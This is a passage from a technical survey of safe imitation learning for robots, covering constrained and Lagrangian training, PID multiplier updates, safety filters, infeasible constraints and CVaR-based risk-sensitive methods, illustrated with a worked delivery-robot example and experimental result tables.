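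Using accidents as labelled violations can be worse than having no labels. Jang and colleagues suggest that data recorders from crashed cars are a natural source of such labels. Suppose the only collision among the 100 delivery runs happened on the middle route, and the engineer gave SafeDICE that run as its one labelled violation. The subtraction would remove the middle route, so the learned policy would take the short route on 87.5% of trips and the collision rate would rise to about 1.8%.

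An experiment in the appendices to *OSIL* replaced up to half of the labelled runs on a navigation task with runs from the mixed set. The results got worse as the share of wrong labels grew, but the method still beat its competitors when 20% were wrong. Cutting the labelled runs from 50 to 5 also made the policy less safe.

Learning a safe policy seems harder when the labels omit a kind of violation than when a moderate number of them are wrong. On two navigation tasks, Burnwal and colleagues tested a labelled set that also included runs that merely scored badly. It contained too few examples of the dangerous behaviour, and none of the methods they tried learned a safe policy. Jang and colleagues had more success in a small grid world, where SafeDICE avoided two kinds of violation even though the labelled and unlabelled data contained them in different proportions, but both kinds appeared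 among the labels. A method that learns only from labelled violations isn't trained to avoid a kind that nobody labelled, whereas a checker built from the written rule can flag it the first time it appears.

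## Training a policy to imitate within a stated limit

Sorting the recordings cannot guarantee a safe policy, because even a policy cloned from compliant runs drifts into situations that no run covers and may break the rule there. An engineer can also build the limit into training. The learner then practises the task, usually in a simulator, and training corrects it when its own behaviour exceeds the limit. The violating runs can stay in the data, because enforcing the limit no longer depends on removing them.

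### A distance to minimise and a price on danger

Constrained imitation takes the CMDP and replaces the unknown reward with closeness to the demonstrators:

$$\min_\pi \; D(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrators, D is a measure of the distance between them, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost. The demonstrations affect only D, so adding more reckless runs would change what the learner tries to imitate but not the limit the operator set.

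Most training algorithms work with the Lagrangian form of the problem, which moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \min_\pi \; D(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) + \lambda \big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes danger. If the best policy at the current λ exceeds the limit, λ increases. If the policy is well within the limit, λ decreases, though never below zero. With a fixed penalty, someone has to guess the right weight in advance, whereas here training adjusts λ to find it.

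The delivery robot's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Its only choice is the route, so a policy is a set of three shares $p_i$, and the demonstrators' shares $q_i$ are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Take D to be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, and let $c_i$ be the collision risk of route i. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{-\lambda c_i}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{-\lambda c_j}}.$$

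At λ = 0 the robot imitates the demonstrations perfectly. As λ rises, it takes the riskier routes less often and the safer ones more often, and its mean risk falls to 0.5% at a λ of about 158.

| Policy | Short | Middle | Long | Mean risk | Mean time | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect clone | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.49% | 11.8 s | 0 |
| Closest under an average limit | 13.5% | 48.0% | 38.5% | 0.50% | 15.8 s | 0.72 |
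| Closest under a per-route limit | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.30% | 16.0 s | 1.20 |
| Always the middle route | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.40% | 14.0 s | 1.61 |

The policy trained under the average limit meets that limit exactly but still takes the forbidden short route on more than one trip in eight. It is only 0.2 seconds faster than the policy that never takes that route, and both are slower than always taking the middle route. The objective measures only resemblance to the demonstrations, not travel time, and the long route gains share because it is safe and some demonstrators used it. An operator who cares about speed has to include travel time in the objective.

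The result also depends on the choice of distance. Ho and Ermon's adversarial method corresponds to a different one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Minimising it under the same average limit gives roughly 15%, 37% and 48%, with an average trip of 16.3 seconds.

The per-route solution is the same policy that resulted from deleting the 70 violating runs. It also solves the problem that Seo and colleagues pose, if the runs to match are all 100 and the safe runs are the 30 compliant ones. They point out that their requirement is equivalent to a hard limit of zero on a cost that is zero for anything found in the safe runs and positive for everything else.

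A penalty with a finite weight λ cannot fully enforce a limit of zero. Suppose each trip along the short route counts as 1 toward the limit and trips along other routes count as 0. By the formula above, the robot takes the short route on 1.5% of trips at λ = 5 and on 0.01% at λ = 10, but the share does not reach zero at any finite λ. For the delivery robot, this is easy to fix by removing the short route from its list of choices, but a robot arm with continuous movements has no such list.

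### One round of training

Real tasks have too many situations to solve by hand, so the learner improves by trial and error. Shao and colleagues build on Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, whose second network is called the discriminator. A typical round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states, actions and costs.
2. Update the discriminator so that its output D(s, a) moves towards 1 on the learner's state–action pairs and towards 0 on the demonstrators'.
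3. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as the reward and λ times the cost as the penalty. The reward is high when the discriminator mistakes the learner for a demonstrator.
4. Update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\, \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where $J_c$ is the learner's average cost in this round and η is a step size.

In step 3, Shao and colleagues limit how much the policy can change in one update and add a small bonus for randomness, so the learner does not discard workable alternatives too early.

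Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking each route on a third of its trips. For each route, an ideal discriminator outputs the robot's share divided by the sum of the robot's and the demonstrators' shares, which gives 0.32, 0.63 and 0.77 for the short, middle and long routes. The rewards are then 1.13, 0.47 and 0.26. With λ at zero, the policy update pushes the robot towards the short route. But the robot's mean risk in this round was 0.83%, so λ rises. Once λ exceeds about 41, the short route's extra penalty outweighs its extra reward, and the robot shifts towards the middle route. The rewards change each round as the robot's shares change and the discriminator adapts.

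If the cost signal counts actual collisions and each round has 200 trips, a policy exactly at the 0.5% limit would finish 37% of rounds without a collision, and λ would fall each time. An engineer can avoid most of this noise by setting each trip's cost to the estimated risk of its route. The expected cost is the same if the estimates are right.

### Two places to get the limit from

The multiplier update needs a value for d, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) take as given in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset*. Their algorithm, LGAIL, adds a Lagrange multiplier to Ho and Ermon's method, so an engineer can train policies for different limits from the same demonstrations. They report that it worked in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards.

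Shao and colleagues set d to the average cost of the recorded runs, which is 1.49% for the delivery robot. A policy that imitates those runs perfectly already meets that limit, so λ settles at zero and the constraint term has no effect.

If the algorithm set the limit by counting collisions in the 100 recorded trips, a risky demonstrator would lead to a loose limit, and the limit would also depend on luck. Two collisions would set it at 2%, which would let the robot take the short route every time. There is a 22% chance of recording no collisions, which would set the limit at zero, and no delivery policy could meet that.

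Unsafe steps are frequent in their experiments, so rare costs are not a problem there. They used 12 simulated tasks, six from Safety Gym and six in which a simulated body walks, runs or swims under an added restriction. Each task had ten demonstrations from agents trained under a cost constraint. In one task, a car must press the correct button while avoiding hazards. Its demonstrators averaged 197 units of cost per episode, at one unit per unsafe step, and that average became the learner's limit.

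They also reran LGAIL with a limit of 90% of the lowest demonstration cost, because Cheng and colleagues had set their limits below the cost of every demonstration. This is close to the delivery operator's situation, where the learner must be safer than its demonstrators. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost exceeded the demonstrators' average. It also gives results for the simulated runner HalfCheetah, where the constraint restricts large actions and the demonstrators' average cost was 548.

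| Method | How it treats cost | Tasks over the demonstrators' average, of 12 | HalfCheetah: share of demonstrators' reward | HalfCheetah: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Ignores it | 7 | 71% | 393 |
| Ho and Ermon's method | Ignores it | 12 | 95% | 392 |
| LGAIL | Multiplier, given limit | 8 | 52% | 1 |
| Basic Lagrangian method | Multiplier, demonstrators' average | 7 | 44% | 0 |
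| Meta-gradient method | Multiplier also tuned on held-out data | 6 | 81% | 0 |
| Alternating method | No multiplier | 5 | 53% | 0 |

The last three rows are Shao and colleagues' own methods. The alternating method checks the learner's average cost in each round. If the cost is within the limit, the method updates the policy to resemble the demonstrators. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost.

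Ho and Ermon's method exceeded the demonstrators' cost on every task, so approximate matching made the learner less safe than the demonstrators. LGAIL exceeded their average cost on eight tasks, although it had trained under a stricter limit. Putting a limit into the objective therefore does not ensure that the trained policy stays within it. Some of the excesses in the table were tiny. A group with a competing method also ran the comparison, so LGAIL might have done better with more careful tuning.

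Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, rely on the demonstrators even more. They assume that the task reward is known and that the demonstrators followed unwritten rules. Their learner maximises the reward while staying within a set distance of the demonstrators' behaviour, and this limit is the safety constraint. The method suits careful demonstrators. If the delivery robot were rewarded for speed, it would tend to use the allowed deviation to take the short route more often, and its collision rate would rise above 1.49%.

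### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose the delivery robot trains on a known reward, the negative of the number of seconds taken, and finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. That policy always takes the short route if λ is below 250 seconds per collision and the middle route if λ is above 250. With a step size of 10,000, a round on the short route raises λ by 10,000 × (0.020 − 0.005) = 150, and a round on the middle route lowers it by 10,000 × (0.005 − 0.004) = 10. Training therefore settles into a cycle of one round on the short route followed by fifteen on the middle route.

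Averaged over the cycle, this is the one-in-sixteen mixture that meets the average limit fastest, but no single round produces a policy that mixes the routes. If the engineer stops training on the wrong round, the robot will always take the short route and collide on 2% of trips.

An imitation objective removes the sudden switch, because under the KL divergence each λ has its own mixture of routes. However, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced a second cause of oscillation to the update rule. The rule adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. λ keeps climbing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost gets down to the limit. At that point λ is too high, and the policy becomes needlessly cautious. λ then falls until the cost rises back to the limit, by which time λ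 is too low. The cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, a pattern Stooke and colleagues saw throughout training in a simulated task with a cost limit of 200.

Slowing the multiplier down does not solve the problem. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs for these methods assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore produce many policies that violate the limit before the multiplier takes full effect, which matters if the learner is practising on a real machine.

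They replaced the update with a PID controller, the standard device behind thermostats and cruise control. In round k, with excess cost $e_k = J_c - d$, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D\, (e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

The sum term is the old rule. The $K_P$ term responds to the current excess, so the penalty weight drops as soon as the cost does. The $K_D$ term responds to the trend and can raise the weight while the cost is still under the limit but climbing. The algorithm also keeps the sum from becoming negative and ignores falling costs in the $K_D$ term. Together, these changes damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations on Safety Gym tasks.

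The controller's three settings and the initial value of λ need tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark suite, reports that a high initial value makes early exploration safer but can keep the learner from completing the task. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers with several interacting constraints and found fairly stable training only in a narrow range of settings. Giving each situation its own multiplier is harder still, because a network has to produce the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this network can wrongly penalise safe places near hazards. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the classic and PID updates are special cases of it.

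Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that does not wait for the multiplier. Let g be the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, and let ‖∇g‖ be how steeply g changes as the policy's parameters change. The shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. If the collision rate is one percentage point too high and falls by two points per unit of parameter change, half a unit is enough. If it falls by only half a point per unit, the policy has to move two units. Their algorithm uses the multiplier

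$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

while the policy is over the limit, with α between 0 and 1 setting how much of the violation to remove at once. The correction is strong where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, and gentle where a large step would overshoot. It disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem. In their navigation and locomotion tests, the learner returned to the limit faster than with earlier methods.

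The policy from the last round may not comply with the limit, so it is sensible to save the policies from many rounds and choose one that measured well. The chosen policy needs a fresh test, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

### Alternating imitation with safety corrections

A multiplier on total cost suits average limits. For rules that apply to every action, Cao and Borrelli use a safety filter instead of a penalty for danger. The filter takes a proposed action and returns the closest safe one. During training, a block of safety steps follows each imitation step and moves the policy's actions towards the filter's outputs. The trained policy then runs without the filter.

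The recorded actions can be unsafe, but from every recorded state, some sequence of allowed actions must still be able to satisfy the constraint from there on. In the delivery robot's data, the point where the routes split meets this condition. A position halfway along the short route does not, because a robot there has already broken the rule, so the engineer would keep the 70 violating runs only up to the split.

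An example shows why they keep the two kinds of step apart. Suppose the demonstrator drove at 10 m/s where the rule allows 8. The usual approach adds a penalty to the imitation loss, so the policy minimises ½(v − 10)² + (w/2)(v − 8)² for speeds v above 8. The minimum is at v = (10 + 8w)/(1 + w), which is 9 m/s for w = 1, 8.18 for w = 10 and 8.02 for w = 100. No finite weight brings the speed down to 8. A larger weight also requires smaller training steps (below about 0.02 for w = 100), which slows the imitation.

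Training alternates imitation steps with safety steps. An imitation step of size 0.1 moves the speed from 8 to 8.2 m/s. Each safety step of size 0.5 halves the excess over 8, so five of them bring the speed down to 8.006. More safety steps bring it closer to 8 without changing the imitation step. Cao and Borrelli prove that if the number of safety steps grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training rounds, the policy's actions on the training states approach the safe set. They also bound how far the result can be from the best safe imitation.

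The proof requires each safety step to move the policy's actions mainly towards their safe targets. A neural network may not do this, because the same parameters determine its actions in every situation, so correcting one action shifts the others. The proof also requires weaker assumptions if the filter recalculates its targets before every safety step. If the targets stay fixed during a block, the network must be able to reproduce all of them exactly, or training can stall outside the safe set.

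Their main experiment is a simulated car race, in which leaving the track or turning more than 90 degrees off course is a violation. The demonstrator is a planning program that violates the limits in 26% of episodes. As the learner takes over more of the driving during training, the program records what it would have done in the situations the learner reaches, a technique called DAgger.

| Method | Violating episodes | Lap time |
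|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Demonstrator with the filter on | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Cloning the demonstrator | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered demonstrator | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Penalty with an adjusted multiplier | 12.8–15.6% | 5.178–5.201 s |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

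A policy cloned from perfectly safe demonstrations still violated the limits in 6.7% of episodes. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 made the car slower and less safe. In the alternating method, the weight only scales the size of the safety steps, and Cao and Borrelli conclude that it only has to be large enough.

That condition matters because at weights of 1 or less, the alternating method violated the limits in 12.7% of episodes, against 9.1% for the penalty. The 1.0% figure comes from six training runs at a weight of 10. The first three had no violations. Cao and Borrelli added the other three after first comparing weights, and those runs violated the limits in 1.9% of episodes. That is probably a fairer estimate, and it is still well below the best penalty's 5.8%.

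The theory doesn't explain this success. The filter changed the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used in the safety steps, and 88% to 95% of the resulting change in the policy's actions occurred in states that needed no correction. This violates the condition on safety steps, as Cao and Borrelli acknowledge.

They found a different explanation in the data. When they trained a new policy by plain cloning on data from an alternating run, it violated the limits in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 30.6% when they used data from an ordinary cloning run. The safety steps had changed where the learner drove early in training, and the demonstrator's answers in those places were safer to copy.

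This limits what an engineer with a fixed set of recordings can expect, since a fixed set contains no new answers from the demonstrator. Cao and Borrelli do use a fixed set of states in one example, where a simple simulated vehicle must not overshoot a boundary. Alternating steps cut the share of violating episodes from 58% to 1% or less. But about 70% of the training states needed a correction, and the learner was minimising a known cost instead of copying a demonstrator. When they changed the task so that only 1.5% of states needed a correction, the method stalled. The delivery robot's recordings look more like this sparse case, because the breach is a single choice at one point.

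The closest safe action can also be a poor stand-in for what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose the short, middle and long routes leave the depot at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Cao and Borrelli's imitation loss is the squared error, which a policy minimises by taking the average recorded heading. The average here is 12 degrees, which is not on any route. The nearest compliant heading is 30 degrees, so the robot would always take the middle route, which is the best compliant policy. If the long route left at 30 degrees and the middle one at 60, the average would be 15 degrees, and the robot would always take the long route. How close two headings are in degrees is unrelated to how close their routes are in travel time. The proof also assumes that any action between two safe ones is safe, but a heading between two routes isn't.

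A safety mechanism can also stay on after training. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, build a layer into the policy that maps every action to a safe one, and they use it both during and after training. In their analysis, the policy's imitation error then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. If the layer is added only after training, the error can grow with the square of the length, because the layer's corrections lead the policy into situations it never encountered in training. Cao and Borrelli likewise recommend a run-time filter as a fallback, since their guarantees cover only the training states.

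### When no policy meets the limit

All these methods assume that some policy can satisfy the constraint. If construction leaves the delivery robot only the short route, $J_c - d$ is positive in every round and the multiplier grows without bound. The penalty soon outweighs the imitation term, and training becomes unstable or stops making progress on the task.

Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, and they cap the multiplier in their analysis. If no policy can meet the limit, the cap keeps the multiplier from growing forever, but the resulting policy still breaks the limit by an amount that depends on the arbitrary choice of cap. A multiplier that keeps climbing while the cost stays level is often a sign of this problem. A slow learner can look the same for a while, so it is worth searching separately for a compliant plan, as in the test for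 needless violations.

Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, study how to train a policy when its constraints cannot all be met. In their example, a car must keep its acceleration below a limit and brake in time for pedestrians. A car travelling at 10 m/s with 10 metres in which to stop has to brake at 5 m/s² or harder, so it cannot obey both rules if the limit is 4 m/s². They argue against deleting demonstrations of such cases, because those demonstrations show what to do in an emergency.

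Their method is a variant of the augmented Lagrangian, which combines multipliers with a squared penalty on violations. Earlier work had shown that for convex problems this approach doesn't break down when the constraints conflict. It converges to the closest feasible problem, in which each constraint has moved by the smallest amount that makes them all satisfiable together. Andrews and colleagues divide the constraints into two groups with separate penalties, and let the penalty on the less important group shrink relative to the other. They prove that, in the convex case, training then respects three priorities in order:

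1. It satisfies the important constraints exactly, provided that this is possible.
2. It makes the violation of the less important constraints as small as it can.
3. Among the policies that remain, it picks the one that best imitates the demonstrator.

If the constraints do not conflict, the method simply solves the original problem.

In a toy simulation, pedestrians sometimes stepped out in front of the car. The demonstrator braked with varying force and hit them in 18% of runs. A policy trained with only the acceleration limit hit them in 31%, because it could not brake hard enough. Giving the acceleration limit and pedestrian safety equal weight produced a policy that violated both constraints and collided in 14% of runs. When pedestrian safety took priority, the policy had no collisions. The simulation was small, and the proof does not strictly apply to it because the neural network is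 not convex. Still, the results show that a demonstrator's risky habits and badly chosen constraints can both cause collisions, and that adding a constraint can make a learner more dangerous.

Someone still has to decide which constraint comes first, and a method that always finds an answer can hide the fact that the original problem had no solution. If only the short route is open and the constraints have no order of priority, the closest feasible problem for the delivery robot has a risk limit of 2% instead of 0.5%. Training would finish normally, and the robot would make every delivery at four times the permitted risk. The engineer therefore has to compare the final policy with the operator's original limit and report any gap.

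The operator might well prefer that the robot wait in the depot, which satisfies the limit. An imitation objective cannot teach it to do this, because none of the 100 demonstrations shows a robot waiting. This makes $q_i$ zero for waiting, so any policy that includes waiting has infinite KL divergence. The engineer would have to add waiting as an explicit fallback or record demonstrations of people who wait and call the operator.

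## Giving weight to rare disasters: risk-sensitive imitation

An average limit controls how often the delivery robot collides, but it doesn't reflect how much worse a collision is than a slow trip. Risk-sensitive methods measure both with a single loss for each run and give extra weight to the runs with the largest losses.

Suppose the operator counts a collision as 600 seconds of lost time. On the short route, a trip then has a loss of 10 seconds without a collision and 610 seconds with one.

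| Route | Loss, clean trip | Loss, collision | Mean loss | Average loss over the worst 5% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 s | 610 s | 22.0 s | 250 s |
| Middle | 14 s | 614 s | 16.4 s | 62 s |
| Long | 20 s | 620 s | 20.6 s | 32 s |

The middle route is best on the mean, but the long route is best on the average over the worst 5%. The long route is six seconds slower than the middle route and has a quarter of its collision risk.

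### The average of the worst outcomes

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall. For a loss Z and a tail share β, here 5%, the formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold ν is the value at risk, the smallest loss that at least 95% of trips stay at or below. On the short route 98% of trips take 10 seconds, so ν is 10. Only collisions exceed it, by 600 seconds each, so the formula gives 10 + (0.02 × 600)/0.05 = 250. Counting trips gives the same answer. The worst five trips in a hundred are on average two collisions and three clean trips, so their average loss is (2 × 610 + 3 × 10)/5 = 250.

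Another common definition, the mean of all losses at or above the threshold, doesn't work here. Every trip on the short route takes at least 10 seconds, so this definition averages all of them and gives 22. The two definitions are guaranteed to agree only when losses have a continuous distribution.

The value at risk is a poor guide by itself. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) objects that it ignores outcomes beyond the threshold, where rare catastrophes occur. The value at risk is 10, 14 and 20 seconds for the three routes, so a robot that minimised it would always take the short route.

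CVaR equals the mean when β is 100% and approaches the worst possible loss as β shrinks, but a smaller β does not always produce a more cautious choice. The long route has the lowest CVaR for any β between about 0.1% and 30%. Below that range, every route's tail contains only collisions, and the short route has the lowest CVaR because a collision there gives a loss of 610 seconds, compared with 614 or 620 on the other routes.

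### How a close imitator can have a worse tail

Suppose the robot copies its demonstrators almost perfectly but collides on 1.99% of trips, compared with their 1.49%. Its mean loss rises by 3 seconds, but its average loss over the worst 5% of trips (its CVaR) rises by about 60 seconds, because all the extra collisions fall within that 5%. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. If the learner's occupancy measure is within a distance δ of the demonstrator's, the gap between their CVaRs can be as large as δ/β, where β is the fraction of trips in the tail.

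In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) observed such tails in practice. They ran the demonstrator and a policy trained with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method for 250 trials each on a simulated one-legged hopper and a simulated humanoid. In both tasks, the trained policy had more very bad runs than the demonstrator.

### Risk-Averse Imitation Learning

The method that Santara and colleagues proposed, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning or RAIL, adds a weighted CVaR term to Ho and Ermon's objective. Each round of training has five steps:

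1. Run the current policy and record a batch of runs.
2. Add up the discriminator's cost over each run. Steps that look unlike the demonstrators' have a high cost.
3. Update the discriminator to separate the learner from the demonstrators more sharply, and to raise the CVaR term.
4. Update the policy to look more like the demonstrators and to lower the average cost of its worst 10% of runs.
5. Adjust the threshold ν, which rises if more than 10% of runs exceed it and falls if fewer do.

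The tests of RAIL used five simulated bodies and each task's true score, which the learner never saw. The table gives the average score over the worst 10% of runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrator | Ho and Ermon's method | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
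| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL's worst runs were better on average than those of Ho and Ermon's method on every task, and better than the demonstrator's on three. However, each average covers only the worst five of 50 runs.

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) uses the same acronym for Reachability-Aided Imitation Learning, an unrelated safety filter that enforces hard constraints and does not involve CVaR.

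### Using the demonstrator's tail as the standard

Lacotte and colleagues pointed out that RAIL compares the learner's tail with the demonstrator's average behaviour, so the demonstrator's own tail plays no part. Their method requires the learner's tail to be no worse than the demonstrator's:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[C^\pi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^\pi) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C^{E}),$$

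where $C^\pi$ and $C^E$ are the total losses of the learner and the demonstrator. A multiplier λ turns the constraint into a price on the tail gap, as in training under a stated limit, but here they tried a few fixed values instead of adjusting λ as training went on.

In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy 100 times and finds the tail thresholds of the learner and the demonstrator under the discriminator's current cost. It scores each of them by mean cost plus λ times the CVaR, then updates the discriminator to widen the gap between the two scores and the policy to lower the learner's score. Training started from a policy already trained for 100 rounds with Ho and Ermon's method, because tail-focused training easily gets stuck when it starts from scratch.

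Lacotte and colleagues also questioned the earlier experiments, because the simulated bodies in them behave deterministically and the policy's randomness was the only source of bad luck. They could not reproduce the tails of very poor runs that Santara and colleagues had reported for Ho and Ermon's method. They therefore added randomness to their four tasks. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one in five pushes in one direction had a random strength between zero and eight times the normal force. The table gives the average score over the worst 30% of runs.

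| Task | Demonstrator | Ho and Ermon's method | RAIL | Lacotte and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 | −1,527 | −1,419 |
| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

Their method had the best tail performance among the learners on all four tasks, but outside CartPole its error bars overlapped with RAIL's. None of the learners matched the demonstrator's tail performance. The method's advantage looks clearer when they count only the ten best of the last 100 policies, but selecting policies by the same measure they report inflates every method's results.

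### Avoiding risk or matching the demonstrator's attitude to it

Santara and colleagues want tail risk to be low "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences", while Lacotte and colleagues want it to be as low as the demonstrator's. Matching the demonstrator makes sense if the demonstrator is careful in ways that are hard to write down, as an experienced surgeon may be.

Doing no worse than the demonstrators is the wrong aim when they are reckless. If a collision counts as a 600-second loss, the delivery robot's demonstrators have a CVaR of about 196 seconds at the 5% level. A robot held only to that standard could take the short route on 70% of trips and the middle route on the rest, and it would collide on 1.52% of trips, three times the operator's limit. If the learner knew the 600-second loss, it would still choose the middle route by minimising the mean loss. But Lacotte and colleagues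 assume that the learner does not know the true loss. It has to compare well with the demonstrators under every loss the discriminator might produce, and one way to do that is to copy them exactly.

RAIL has this problem too, despite its aim. The cost in its tail term also comes from the discriminator, so it penalizes most heavily the runs that look least like the demonstrators'. A trip along the short route looks like most of the demonstrations, and nothing in the objective marks it as dangerous. To avoid the demonstrators' risks, an engineer would have to put the operator's loss, such as the 600 seconds per collision, into the tail term and use the discriminator only to measure resemblance.

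Lacotte and colleagues left for future work an agent that can be set to be more or less cautious than its demonstrator.

### Work since 2025

In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that the average and one CVaR capture only a narrow part of a demonstrator's attitude to risk, so they match the whole distribution of total reward. They also criticise the earlier algorithms for producing policies that depend only on the current situation. A demonstrator's willingness to take risks may also depend on how the run has gone so far. For example, a courier may take the short route only when already late. A policy that doesn't take lateness into account can only copy the average of the courier's two behaviours.

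They add the reward collected so far, rounded to a grid, to what the policy observes. One of their algorithms, RS-BC, counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation with each running total. The other, RS-KT, needs a model of the environment. It estimates the demonstrator's distribution of total rewards and solves a linear program for the policy whose distribution is closest. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs does not grow with the number of situations.

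On 50 small random problems with 10,000 demonstrations each, the average distance from the demonstrator's distribution was 0.005 for RS-BC, 0.011 for RS-KT and 0.068 for ordinary cloning. When the demonstrator's choices did not depend on the past, ordinary cloning did slightly better than both. The algorithms need a known reward and a finite list of situations, so they are far from usable on a robot arm. Even a perfect match would reproduce the delivery demonstrators' 610-second trips along with their 10-second ones.

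Other work lets the engineer choose the attitude to risk. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward that can vary at random. They look for a reward under which, for any score, the demonstrator is no more likely than the learner to fall below it. The policy then maximises a risk measure that the engineer picks, usually the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. They tested the method on tasks with rare penalties, such as a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points whenever a simulated runner exceeded a set speed. With ten demonstrations, the runner scored 3,469, compared with 2,828 for behavioural cloning and 3,540 for the demonstrator.

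Those demonstrators had themselves been trained to maximise CVaR. Wu and colleagues report that the choice of risk measure matters little as long as it is not too far from the demonstrator's own preference. A cautious engineer's risk measure would be far from a reckless demonstrator's preference, so the results offer little reassurance for that case.

Cautious engineers could make better use of reckless demonstrations if they could separate what the demonstrators wanted from how the demonstrators treated risk. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), a learner inferred a simulated teacher's reward from choices about how a robot should move among pedestrians. Some teachers weighed outcomes by their true probabilities and others distorted the probabilities, as people often do. The learner recovered a better reward when it modeled the teacher's attitude to risk correctly.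 *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the attitude itself. Its algorithm could roughly identify a simulated person's risk measure after about 100 choices, even when that person chose the best option only 60% of the time.

An engineer could keep the inferred goal and replace the inferred attitude toward risk with the operator's. The delivery recordings probably contain too little information for this, because the same choice repeated 70 times fits both a belief that collisions do little harm and a belief that they are unlikely.

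The engineer can also make the demonstrator cautious before imitation starts. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher policy with precise information about its surroundings and an adjustable level of caution. A second policy then learned to copy the teacher using only a depth camera and the robot's own sensors. The second policy completed tasks about as well as policies that ignored risk. In a difficult cube-picking test, cautious settings gave a better average over the worst 20% of attempts, while risk-seeking settings grasped the cube sooner and had a higher overall average. All training and testing took place in simulation.

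### Limits and rare events

Minimising CVaR does not set a limit on risk. If building work left only the short route open, that route would have the lowest CVaR and the robot would take it. The choice also depends on the penalty for a collision. Minimising the mean selects the short route over the middle one at any penalty below the 250 seconds found earlier. Minimising the average over the worst 5% does so only below 12.5 seconds, which is a much stricter standard but still does not guarantee that the robot avoids the short route.

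To set a limit, the engineer has to put CVaR into the constraint, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with the total cost of a run. This works well if accidents vary in severity, because a few very severe ones count heavily. It adds nothing if the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. For collision rates under 5%, the average cost over the worst 5% of trips is exactly 20 times the collision rate, so a CVaR limit of 10% is equivalent to the operator's 0.5% average limit.

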